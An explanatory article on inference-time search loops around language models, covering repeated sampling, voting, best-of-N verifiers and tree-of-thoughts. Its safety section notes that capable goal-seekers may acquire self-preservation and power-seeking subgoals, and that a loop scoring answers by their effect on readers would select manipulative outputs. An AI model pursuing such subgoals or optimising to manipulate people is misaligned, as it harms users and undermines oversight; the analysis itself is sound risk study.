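# Search built around language models: how inference-time loops work, where the goal lies and what they do to risk

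## What does it mean to put a language model inside a search loop?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. A search loop is an ordinary computer program that calls the model several times on the same problem, scores the outputs, and keeps or extends the best. Search loops are one type of inference-time scaling, which means spending more computation when a model answers rather than when developers train it. Raschka (2026) writes in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning* that every major provider relies on some form of inference-time scaling.

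### One answer is one draw

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The surrounding software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, write the probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens as a product:

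$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's learned weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. The weights and the prompt together determine a probability for every possible answer. These probabilities form the base distribution, and a user reads a single sample from it. For example, if a model gives correct answers to some question a total probability of 0.2, about four in five users will see a wrong answer and the rest will see a right one, even though they all use the same model.

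Instead of sampling, software can also choose the most probable token every time, a method called greedy decoding. This does not reliably find the most probable answer as a whole, because each token is chosen without checking what follows, and a likely first word can lead into an unlikely sentence.

### First instinct and calculation

A strong chess player can glance at a position and think of a move at once, having met thousands of similar positions before. This is a heuristic, which here means a fast judgement from learned patterns. The player may then calculate: if I take the pawn, the rook recaptures, then my queen has a check; if I wait instead, the pawn is lost. This calculation is search, because the player generates alternatives, evaluates where they lead, and chooses one.

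Intuition accounts for much of chess skill. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) showed 56 positions for five seconds each to 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, and asked which side stood better. Although the players had little time to calculate, their playing strength explained 44% of the variance in their errors.

But instinct does not account for all of expert chess skill. In *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, Vidulich and Tsang (2026) compared 20 grandmasters in games allowing about three minutes a move and in blitz games allowing 7.5 seconds. They used a chess program to measure how much worse each move was than the best one available. The average loss was 0.20 of a pawn per move in the slower games and 0.38 in blitz. They also describe an earlier laboratory study by Moxley and colleagues, in which players thought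 aloud. The stronger players stuck with the first move they mentioned in 73% of easy positions but only 22% of hard ones.

The psychologist Herbert Simon held that expertise combines pattern recognition with selective search, and a search loop divides the work in much the same way. The heuristic core is the language model inside the loop, treated as producing each proposal from learned patterns, with no outer search. The scaffold is the program code that calls the model repeatedly and decides what to do with its outputs.

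### Three parts and a short program

Every search loop has three parts:

- a generator, which proposes answers or steps (usually the language model);
- an evaluator, which scores them (a test suite, a proof checker, a trained scoring network, or a language model acting as judge);
- a controller, the rule that decides what to sample next, what to keep and when to stop.

Suppose the question is "Write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers." The programmer supplies three tests: the list [5] should give 5, [9, 1, 2] should give 2, and [1, 2, 3, 10] should give 2.5. A minimal loop looks like this:

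```
best, best_score = none, -1
repeat up to 20 times:
    answer = model.sample(question)    # generator
    score  = run_tests(answer)         # evaluator: 0 to 3 tests passed
    if score > best_score:             # controller, from here down
        best, best_score = answer, score
    if best_score == 3: stop
return best
```

On the first pass, the model might write a function that returns the middle item of the list. It gets [5] right and the other two wrong, so it scores 1, and the controller keeps it because there is nothing better yet. The second function sorts the list first. It also gets [9, 1, 2] right but wrongly returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 10], so it scores 2. The third sorts the list and averages the two middle numbers when the length is even. It scores 3, so the loop stops and returns it.

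The model did not change between the first pass and the third. Each call started from the same prompt, with no record of the earlier ones, and only the code around the model kept the loop going. A small change to that code makes the loop cumulative by adding the best attempt so far, and the test it failed, to the next prompt. The new prompt changes the distribution the model samples from, so each pass can build on the last.

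The choice of tests matters because the loop selects only for the score. If the second and third lists had been [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3, 4], a function that computed the plain average would have passed every test, and the loop would have returned it as a median function.

Real systems follow the same outline at larger scale. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and describes the system as, at its core, a search algorithm. One example is finding a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles and no loops of length four. The generator is a language model that rewrites programs. The evaluator is fixed code, typically supplied by the user, that runs each program and scores the result. Better-scoring programs go back to the model to be rewritten again. In the mode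 the team mostly used, the programs were themselves search procedures, so one slow call to the model could start a search through millions of candidates that used little compute.

The three parts are roles, and one component can fill more than one of them. Welleck and colleagues open their survey with a short program that asks a model for ten proofs of a theorem, five by contradiction and five by induction, then asks the same model which is best, so the model is both generator and evaluator. Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, adds another role that some loops need, which is predicting the state a proposed step would produce. Li separates all these roles from the control program, which makes it easier to see what a given system takes from the model and what a programmer wrote.

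### The earlier pattern: AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Game-playing programs used this arrangement before language models did. No one had managed to write good rules of thumb for Go by hand. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo initially learned from databases of games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero extended self-play to chess and shogi.

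AlphaZero's network does both the proposing and scoring jobs described above. Given a board position, it returns a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The controller is a hand-written tree search that uses these outputs to decide which lines of play to explore further. A good heuristic lets a search examine far fewer options. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that in chess AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, and lost none of 100 games.

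In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured how much search contributes by running AlphaZero's move-proposing network alone and then with 400 simulated lines of play per move. Search raised its Elo rating from 1777 to 2470, a gap at which the stronger player should take roughly 98% of the points. The comparison somewhat overstates search's contribution, since the network was built to work with search. A heuristic can be strong without explicit search. The same team trained a different network, which does no explicit search during play, to imitate Stockfish's evaluations, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against human opponents online.

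A strong chess network can still miss an obvious move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. In one position, White can give checkmate in a single move, but the network assigned that move a probability of 28.8% and a different move 35.8%. A program that tried each legal move and checked for mate would have found the right one.

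The analogy with language models is limited. Chess has exact rules and an undisputed result, so the evaluator always has a firm basis. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built an AlphaZero-style search around a language model in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, but they say it remains an open question how to design good value functions for general conversation.

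### Search outside the model and inside it

Schultz and colleagues also distinguish external search, in which a scaffold runs the search across many model calls, from internal search, in which the model carries out the search within one call.

They tested both external and internal search on chess, using a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on game data. Without search, the model had an estimated rating of 2923. An external controller running 2,000 simulations per move raised that to 3209. The higher rating is approximate because the searching version could not have kept to the blitz time limits behind the reference ratings. For internal search, they trained the model further on search trees written out as text. In one position, the model first ranked a non-winning move highest, then wrote out the top three lines one step further and switched to the only winning move, without an outside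 program directing the comparison. Its play also improved when it was asked to write larger trees.

Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long workings before answering, run a looser version of the search loop in their own text, where they propose, check and go back. Researchers have defined some of these behaviours in order to count them. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) defines backtracking as abandoning a path and explicitly returning to try another. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) separates steps that work out the last idea from steps that open a new branch, which are often marked by words like "alternatively" or "what if".

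Some search happens inside a network's activations and does not appear in its output. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, trained a small classifier to read the internal activations of Leela's network. In positions where Leela found a single best line, the classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, and interventions on those activations showed that the network was using the information. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, though this varied a great deal with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override look-ahead in the same kind of network. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied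 a language model that deliberates in its activations instead of in words. On multiple-choice questions, it spread probability across the options, then came to favor one, and in 32% of cases later switched to another.

The term "heuristic core" is therefore an idealisation that treats a single model call as if it involved no search. The idealisation is fairly strong for current reasoning models, because one call may already contain a good deal of search. A scaffold that calls such a model twenty times may then be searching over the results of other searches. The term is still useful for asking what the outer loop adds to a single call.

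### Why this matters for safety

One long-standing proposal for making advanced AI safer is to build systems that only answer questions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes the hope that a system confined to stating its beliefs would never acquire the drive to change the world that makes goal-seeking systems dangerous. The danger is means-end behaviour, which is taking steps because of what they lead to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that almost any goal creates subgoals, and that some of these, such as self-preservation and gaining power, should be expected in sufficiently capable goal-seekers because they help with nearly every goal.

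The designers of a language model may leave out means-end behaviour, but someone else may put it back by adding a search loop with a page of code. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) counts a question-answering system as agentic if it breaks a goal into parts, issues intermediate queries, evaluates partial results, revises its plan and decides when to stop. A scaffold can do all of this while the user sees only the question and the answer.

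Some researchers would deliberately put the agency in the code around the model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes placing a predictor with no goals of its own inside scaffold code that people can read and audit, so that the system's aims are explicit instead of hidden in learned weights. This is an advantage over a single opaque agent, at least when the predictor is as free of goals as the proposal requires and someone audits the code.

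The evaluator largely determines what a search loop selects for. A loop that scores proofs with a proof checker selects for valid proofs, which seems unlikely to do much harm. But if the evaluator scores each candidate answer by what its reader is likely to do next, such as buy something or keep talking, the loop will pick answers for their effect on people. This is true even if the model was built only to predict text and no single call to it was aimed at such an effect. People disagree about whether this amounts to goal-directedness, and whether it belongs to the model, the scaffold or the two together.

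## How do repeated sampling, voting and best-of-N selection work?

The simplest search loops send a model the same prompt N times and return one of the N complete answers, without building a tree. They differ in how they choose that answer, and most of the value of the extra samples depends on the selection method.

### Coverage

Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly with probability $p$ on each try. One sample is then wrong with probability $1-p$. The samples are independent, so all $N$ are wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$. Coverage is the chance that at least one is right:

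$$\text{coverage}(N) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

At $p = 0.05$, 64 samples are all wrong with probability $0.95^{64}$, or about 0.04, so coverage is about 96%. As a rule of thumb, $3/p$ samples give 95% coverage, so a model that is right 5% of the time needs 60 samples and one that is right 0.1% of the time needs 3,000.

If $p$ is zero, more sampling doesn't help. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) took up to 10,000 samples per problem from a range of models. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. Every model in the Pythia family stayed at zero. The team suspected that the Pythia models had been trained on too little code.

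Coverage of a whole benchmark rises more slowly than the formula predicts for a single problem with the average $p$. For example, if one problem has $p = 0.5$ and another has $p = 0.001$, the average is about 0.25. A single problem with that $p$ would reach 94% coverage in ten samples, but the pair reaches about 50%, because the easy problem is almost certain to be covered and the hard one still has only about a 1% chance. Brown and colleagues found that benchmark coverage often followed a curve of the form $e^{aN^b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, although the curve fitted one set of formal proofs badly. Over a wide range, each tenfold increase in samples raised coverage by a similar amount.

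One set of $n$ stored samples is enough to estimate coverage, which programmers call pass@k, for every $N$ up to $n$ without rerunning the loop. If $c$ of the samples are right, the chance that a random $N$ of them contains no right answer is $\binom{n-c}{N}/\binom{n}{N}$, and the coverage estimate is one minus that chance.

"Large Language Monkeys" tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time resolved 43% with one. Five attempts with DeepSeek also resolved more issues than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at under a third of the price. The comparison favors repeated sampling, because the same tests were used to choose a fix and to grade it. A developer with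 a new bug would have to write those tests first.

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sample has the right answer, so high coverage can be useless. If the true answers are whole numbers from 0 to 99, a program that guesses at random in that range will cover 95% of the questions with 300 guesses at each, but nothing will show which guess is right. Brown and colleagues therefore separate coverage from precision, which is how often a system can pick out the correct samples. To check whether their own right answers were lucky guesses, they read 105 worked solutions in which a small Llama model had reached the right answer to a school maths problem. The reasoning was sound in over 90% of them, so the text usually contained evidence that a good evaluator could find.

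### Voting for the most common answer

Unlike formal proofs and code, arithmetic word problems usually don't come with a way to check an answer, and voting is the easiest substitute. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many worked solutions to each problem and returned the most common final answer, ignoring the working.

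One of their examples asks how far Henry rode between two stops on a 60-mile cycling trip, if he made the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. One sampled solution computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. The method rests on the hypothesis that different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

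The vote has a precise interpretation. The model's probability of a final answer $a$ is the sum over every piece of reasoning $r$ that could lead to it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid x)$$

The probability that a model gives the final answer $a$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in $a$. There are far too many possible texts to add up, but the share of samples that end in $a$ estimates the sum. Self-consistency picks the most common answer among the samples, so it estimates the model's most probable final answer, which can differ from the answer at the end of its single most probable text.

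With 40 samples, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. In most cases, five or ten samples were enough for most of the gain. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability PaLM-540B gave to the whole solution, adjusted for length, and got 74.1%. The weights made little difference because the model had assigned nearly the same probability to all its solutions, right or wrong.

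They also found that accuracy tended to rise with the share of samples that agreed with the winner, so low agreement is a useful warning. High agreement is less reassuring, because the vote converges on the most probable answer whether or not it is right. For example, if the right answer has probability 30%, one wrong answer has 40%, and the other 30% is spread over answers that never repeat, a vote over enough samples will almost certainly pick the wrong answer.

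| Samples | Voting returns the right answer | A perfect verifier returns it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 35% | 97% |
| 40 | 22% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

When the model's most common answer is wrong, a few votes help slightly because they filter out the scattered answers, but each vote after that makes the wrong answer more certain to win. Across a whole benchmark, the accuracy of voting levels off at the share of problems where the model's most common answer is right.

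Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) describes an extension for free-form text in which a language model reads all the responses and picks the one most consistent with the rest.

### Best-of-N with a checker or a trained verifier

Best-of-N gives every answer a score $s$ and returns the one with the highest:

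$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_N} s(x, y_i)$$

*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists majority votes, reward models (networks trained to rate answers), verifiers and other judges as possible sources of the score. If the score comes from an exact checker, such as a program that validates formal proofs, any answer that passes is right, and the success rate equals coverage. A good test suite comes close to this.

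Where no checker exists, a team can train a verifier. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, created GSM8K and set out the recipe that later work built on:

1. Fine-tune a language model, the generator, on the training problems for two passes. With longer training its samples became too alike.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each one right or wrong by its final answer alone.
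3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict that label from the problem and the solution.
4. On a new problem, sample 100 solutions and return the one with the highest verifier score.

This is an outcome verifier, because its labels depend only on how the solution ended. A 6-billion-parameter generator with such a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, so the loop improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

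The verifier brought no benefit when the training set was small. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a hint that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of thorough checking. Accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem, then began to fall. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, which are more likely to turn up as the number of samples grows.

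### Verifiers that score each step

An outcome label marks a solution correct if it reaches the right answer, even through bad reasoning. When a long solution fails, the label doesn't show where the error is. A process verifier instead scores every step.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark the steps of model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a collection much harder than GSM8K. They marked each solution up to its first mistake, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team mostly chose wrong solutions that its current verifier rated highly, because the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each.

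The ranking uses the product of each solution's step scores, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.82. If one drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. The product slightly penalises long solutions, but using the lowest step score instead made little difference (77.6% against 78.2% on the main test).

That main test used 500 held-out MATH problems, with 1,860 solutions to each from a generator built on GPT-4. Best-of-N with the process verifier solved 78.2% of the problems. It beat both the outcome verifier and the plain vote at every value of $N$, and its lead grew as $N$ rose. In one hand-picked example, the generator correctly simplified $\tan 100^\circ + 4\sin 100^\circ$ only about once in a thousand tries, so around two of the 1,860 solutions would be correct. That is too few for voting to have a realistic chance, but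 the process verifier ranked a correct solution first.

The team also tested all three methods on 234 questions from recent exams that the models could not have seen, with 100 samples each:

| Exam | Majority vote | Outcome verifier | Process verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10/12 (competition maths) | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
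| All questions | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome verifier's small overall lead over voting came entirely from the competition questions. Voting worked better on the three easier exams.

The two large verifiers had learned from different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions. Step labels again gave better results, although these came from the large process verifier rather than from people. Earlier work by Uesato and colleagues had found that step labels made no difference to final accuracy on grade-school problems. Lightman's team attributed this to the small amount of step-level feedback in that study.

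Human step labels are expensive, so later teams looked for cheaper labels. Math-Shepherd samples several continuations from a step and rates it by how often they reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads only ordinary language.

A process verifier is still a trained model, so its judgements are fallible. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process verifiers are as opaque and as easy to game as learned judges of whole answers, and favours programmed checks where possible. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process verifiers typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that they do worse than language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step.

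### Combining votes and scores

A weighted vote adds up the verifier scores of all the samples that share a final answer, and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} s(x, y_i)$$

With many samples, each answer's total is proportional to its probability times its average score. In the earlier example, the right answer had probability 30% and the main wrong answer 40%. The right answer now wins if its average score is more than a third higher than the wrong answer's. For instance, average scores of 0.8 and 0.5 give totals in the ratio 0.24 to 0.20.

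This can help a right answer that would narrowly lose the vote, but it seldom helps one that is rarely sampled. A right answer with probability 1% would need an average score 40 times that of the same rival. Plain best-of-N can select such an answer on the basis of a single high score, but it will also select a wrong answer if just one sample of it scores abnormally high.

Cobbe and colleagues tried a compromise in which only the top-ranked solutions vote. Using the top three to five worked best with 100 samples, and using about the top 30 worked best with 3,200. Lightman and colleagues found that weighted voting did not noticeably improve on their process verifier alone, so voting seems to help most when the verifier is weak.

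Another option is to combine several verifiers, but nobody knows in advance which ones to trust on a given question. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates each verifier's reliability from the pattern of agreement among them, without using any correct answers. If verifiers make their errors independently, the more accurate ones will agree with the others more often. Real verifiers make some of the same errors, so the method first converts their scores into yes-or-no verdicts, with cut-offs chosen to make the errors look as independent as possible. It clearly beat both a plain average of the verifiers and a majority vote in every setting except a set of problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a plain average was already close to the best possible combination.

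Sometimes no verifier can judge a whole answer, but one can check parts of it. For example, a reading of a medical scan might name the type of scan, the organ and the abnormality. Zhang and colleagues break the candidate answers into such claims and use a limited number of checks on the claims most likely to change which candidate wins. One check can count in favour of some candidates and against others. In an idealised case, 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, and six checks identify the right one. Testing whole candidates one at a time would take 60 checks to reach a 95% success rate. Real candidates don't fit this pattern so neatly, and the method still can't select a right answer if none of the candidates is right. On four sets of medical image questions, 16 samples included a right answer for only 61.5% to 82.1% of the questions.

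### Why more samples stop helping

Brown and colleagues showed how wide the gap between coverage and selection can become. When they increased the number of samples from a small Llama model on MATH problems from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tested three selection methods: a plain vote, best-of-N with a reward model, and a weighted vote. The largest improvement from any of these over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

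The plain vote levels off because rare right answers never become the most common ones. Best-of-N needs a different explanation, since one rare right answer with a high score should be enough. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) offers one. If each sample is right with probability $p$, then about $pN$ of the $N$ samples are right and $(1-p)N$ are wrong. Best-of-N succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one, so the result depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions.

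For small $N$, ordinary scores matter most. Let $q$ be the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. With two samples, best-of-N succeeds if both are right, or if one is right and outscores the other. The success rate is $p^2 + 2p(1-p)q$, which differs from the single-sample rate $p$ by

$$p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

A second sample therefore helps if $q$ is above one half. For very large $N$, only the extreme scores count, and the side with the heavier upper tail wins. The two conditions are separate, so there are four possible patterns:

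| Right answers usually outscore wrong ones? | Heavier upper tail | As N grows, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right answers | rises steadily |
| Yes | Wrong answers | rises, then falls |
| No | Right answers | falls, then recovers |
| No | Wrong answers | falls steadily |

Yano and colleagues work this out for scores that follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of $m$ such scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$. The square root keeps growing with $m$, so the group with the larger spread eventually produces the highest score, even if its average is lower. When right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls. The wrong answers catch up at about

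$$N^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{wrong}}-\sigma_{\text{right}})^2}\right)$$

For example, suppose right answers' scores have mean 1.5 and spread 1, and wrong answers' scores have mean 0 and spread 1.5. Then $N^*$ is about 90, where $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ is 3 and both groups have a top score of around 4.5. If the right answers' mean were 2 instead, $N^*$ would be close to 3,000. A modest improvement in the verifier can move the turning point a long way, though the formula is only a rough guide to the best number of samples.

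Even when right answers eventually get the top score as $N$ grows, the failure rate falls more slowly than the coverage formula suggests. With a perfect verifier, it falls exponentially. At $p = 0.3$, going from 10 samples to 20 cuts it from 2.8% to 0.08%, a factor of 35. With bell-curve scores, it falls roughly as a power of $N$. If it fell as $1/N$, the same doubling would only halve it.

To test the theory, the team reused Brown's samples and scored them with six reward models. The samples contain 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model. Right answers had the higher average score in about 89% of cases, but wrong answers often had the larger spread, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall as more samples are drawn. The peak that Cobbe's team saw at 400 samples fits this pattern. A benchmark average may also stay flat while accuracy rises on some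 problems and falls on others.

The same analysis gives a rule for when to stop sampling that doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. After at least 32 samples, the program fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the higher-scoring one as the right answers. It stops if the lower-scoring curve has the larger spread and the number of samples has passed the estimated $N^*$. The main test used a reward model especially prone to late declines in accuracy. On the datasets where accuracy declined, the rule beat ordinary best-of-N and used far fewer samples. It brought no gain where accuracy kept rising.

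The rule assumes that the higher curve represents the right answers. If it doesn't, the program may stop just before accuracy would have recovered. The theory also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, so it does not yet cover essays, advice or other open-ended work.

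## How do tree-of-thoughts and Monte Carlo tree search work on text?

Voting and best-of-N compare finished answers. If a model makes a mistake in its first line, it still uses compute to write the rest. Tree search scores unfinished answers, so it can drop a bad beginning early and try several continuations of a good one.

### Turning text into positions and moves

A chess program knows what a position is and which moves are legal. A program that searches over text needs its own version of both. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, defines them as follows:

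- the state is the problem plus everything written so far, $s = [z_0, z_1, \dots, z_t]$, where $z_0$ is the prompt and each later $z_i$ is a "thought", such as an equation, a sentence or a paragraph;
- an action is the writing of one more thought;
- the successor is the old text with the new thought added, $s' = s + [z_{t+1}]$;
- the value is an estimate of how promising a partial text is.

A separate goal test determines whether a text is a finished, valid solution.

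A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ possible thoughts of ten tokens. The program can't list them all, so the model proposes a handful. The scaffold can sample the model several times independently, or prompt it once for a list of different options. Independent sampling suits long thoughts such as paragraphs, which will differ anyway. A list suits short ones, because the earlier options are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them. But Sharon warns that models trained to be helpful assistants tend to fill such lists with variations on a few likely ideas.

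The value estimate is also less reliable than in classical search. A route planner can use the straight-line distance to the destination, which never overestimates the remaining journey, so some algorithms can guarantee the shortest route. A language model's score for a half-finished argument has no such property, so a search that relies on it may discard the only path to the right answer.

A state in Sharon's sense is a history, and the current situation is only implicit in it. Sharon's worked example uses Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks. A sits on B, B sits on C, and the goal is to have C on B. The first two moves put A on the table and then B on A. The model next proposes moving A onto C, which is illegal because B is on top of A. A simulator that tracks the blocks can reject the move. Without one, the model has to keep track of the blocks itself.

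### One puzzle, step by step

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of search on the Game of 24. The player must make 24 from four given numbers, using each number once and any of the four basic arithmetic operations. According to *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023), any four numbers allow nearly 13,000 distinct expressions. A conventional program could try them all almost instantly, so the game is useful only as a test.

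In one puzzle, the goal is to reach 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. A thought is one equation, which replaces two of the numbers with their result, so a complete solution takes three thoughts. The scaffold uses two main prompts. The first has the model propose possible next steps, in lines like "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4 4 10)". The second has it rate whether the remaining numbers can reach 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The model may try a few sums first, or judge that the numbers are plainly too big or too small. The scaffold samples this rating three times per candidate.

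The table shows how a first step might go, with two points for "sure", one for "maybe" and none for "impossible". The ratings are invented, but the last column is correct.

| Proposed step | Numbers left | Three ratings | Points | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, maybe | 5 | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, maybe, maybe | 4 | Yes |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | No |
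| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2 | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 | No |

Yao and colleagues kept the best five candidates at each step. To keep the example small, suppose the scaffold keeps two. It drops the other three, including 3, 4, 9, which leads to the solution (9 − 3) × 4. The mistake does no harm here because the two candidates it keeps also lead to solutions.

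At the second step, the model proposes continuations for each survivor. From 4, 4, 10 it might suggest 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6, or 4 + 4 = 8, leaving 8 and 10. From 6, 9, 13 it might suggest 13 − 9 = 4, which also leaves 4 and 6. The model should rate 4 and 6 "sure" and 8 and 10 "impossible", so both places go to the same pair of numbers. The scaffold compares texts, and these two have the same equations in a different order, so it calls the model on both. Sharon lists detecting such duplicates reliably as an open problem for text in general. In this game, an easy fix is to treat the remaining numbers as the state, as *Everything of Thoughts* (2023) does.

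At the third step, the model writes 4 × 6 = 24 and then the whole expression, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Ordinary code can check the arithmetic.

### Beams and backtracking

The procedure above is a beam search. At each level of the tree, it keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions, called the beam, and discards the others for good. Text-generation software has long used beam search on single tokens, ranking partial sentences by their probability. Tree-of-thoughts applies it to whole steps and ranks them by the model's ratings, though a process verifier could supply the ratings instead.

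A beam limits the computation a search needs. With a beam of five, the scaffold keeps at most 15 partial solutions over three levels. If it instead kept the five best continuations of every partial solution, it would have 5, then 25, then 125, or 155 in all. However, beam search can't recover a partial solution it has dropped.

Depth-first search can go back. It follows the most promising candidate until it reaches an answer or the rating falls too low, then returns to the previous state and tries the next candidate. Suppose the model had rated 9 − 4 = 5 highest in the puzzle above:

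1. The controller moves to 5, 10, 13, which looks harmless.
2. The model proposes 10 ÷ 5 = 2. This leaves 2 and 13, which can make 26 but not 24, so the model rates the pair impossible.
3. The controller goes back to 5, 10, 13 and tries 13 − 5 = 8. This leaves 8 and 10, another dead end.
4. When it has no more proposals to try from 5, 10, 13, the controller returns to the original four numbers and takes the next-best first step, 13 − 9 = 4.

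The scaffold sends the whole state with every call, so it can backtrack by sending an earlier text, and the model needs no special ability for this. Depth-first order can take slightly less computation, because servers store intermediate results for the text they have just processed and can extend that text without starting again. Newer serving software narrows this advantage by reusing stored results for any texts that share a beginning.

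Yao and colleagues used beam search for the Game of 24 and depth-first search for crosswords, where solutions are longer and an early mistake may not show until several words later.

### What tree-of-thoughts achieved in 2023

The original experiments used GPT-4 in May 2023, so their scores are out of date, but the controls are still useful. The test set was 100 of the harder games from a collection of 1,362 ranked by how long people take to solve them. In the table, chain-of-thought means the model wrote its intermediate equations in one pass before the answer.

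| Method | Games solved | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3% | |
| One chain-of-thought | 4.0% | |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9.0% | |
| Up to ten revisions of a direct answer | 27% | |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | $0.13 |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% | $0.47 |
| Tree-of-thoughts, beam of one | 45% | |
| Tree-of-thoughts, beam of five | 74% | $0.74 |

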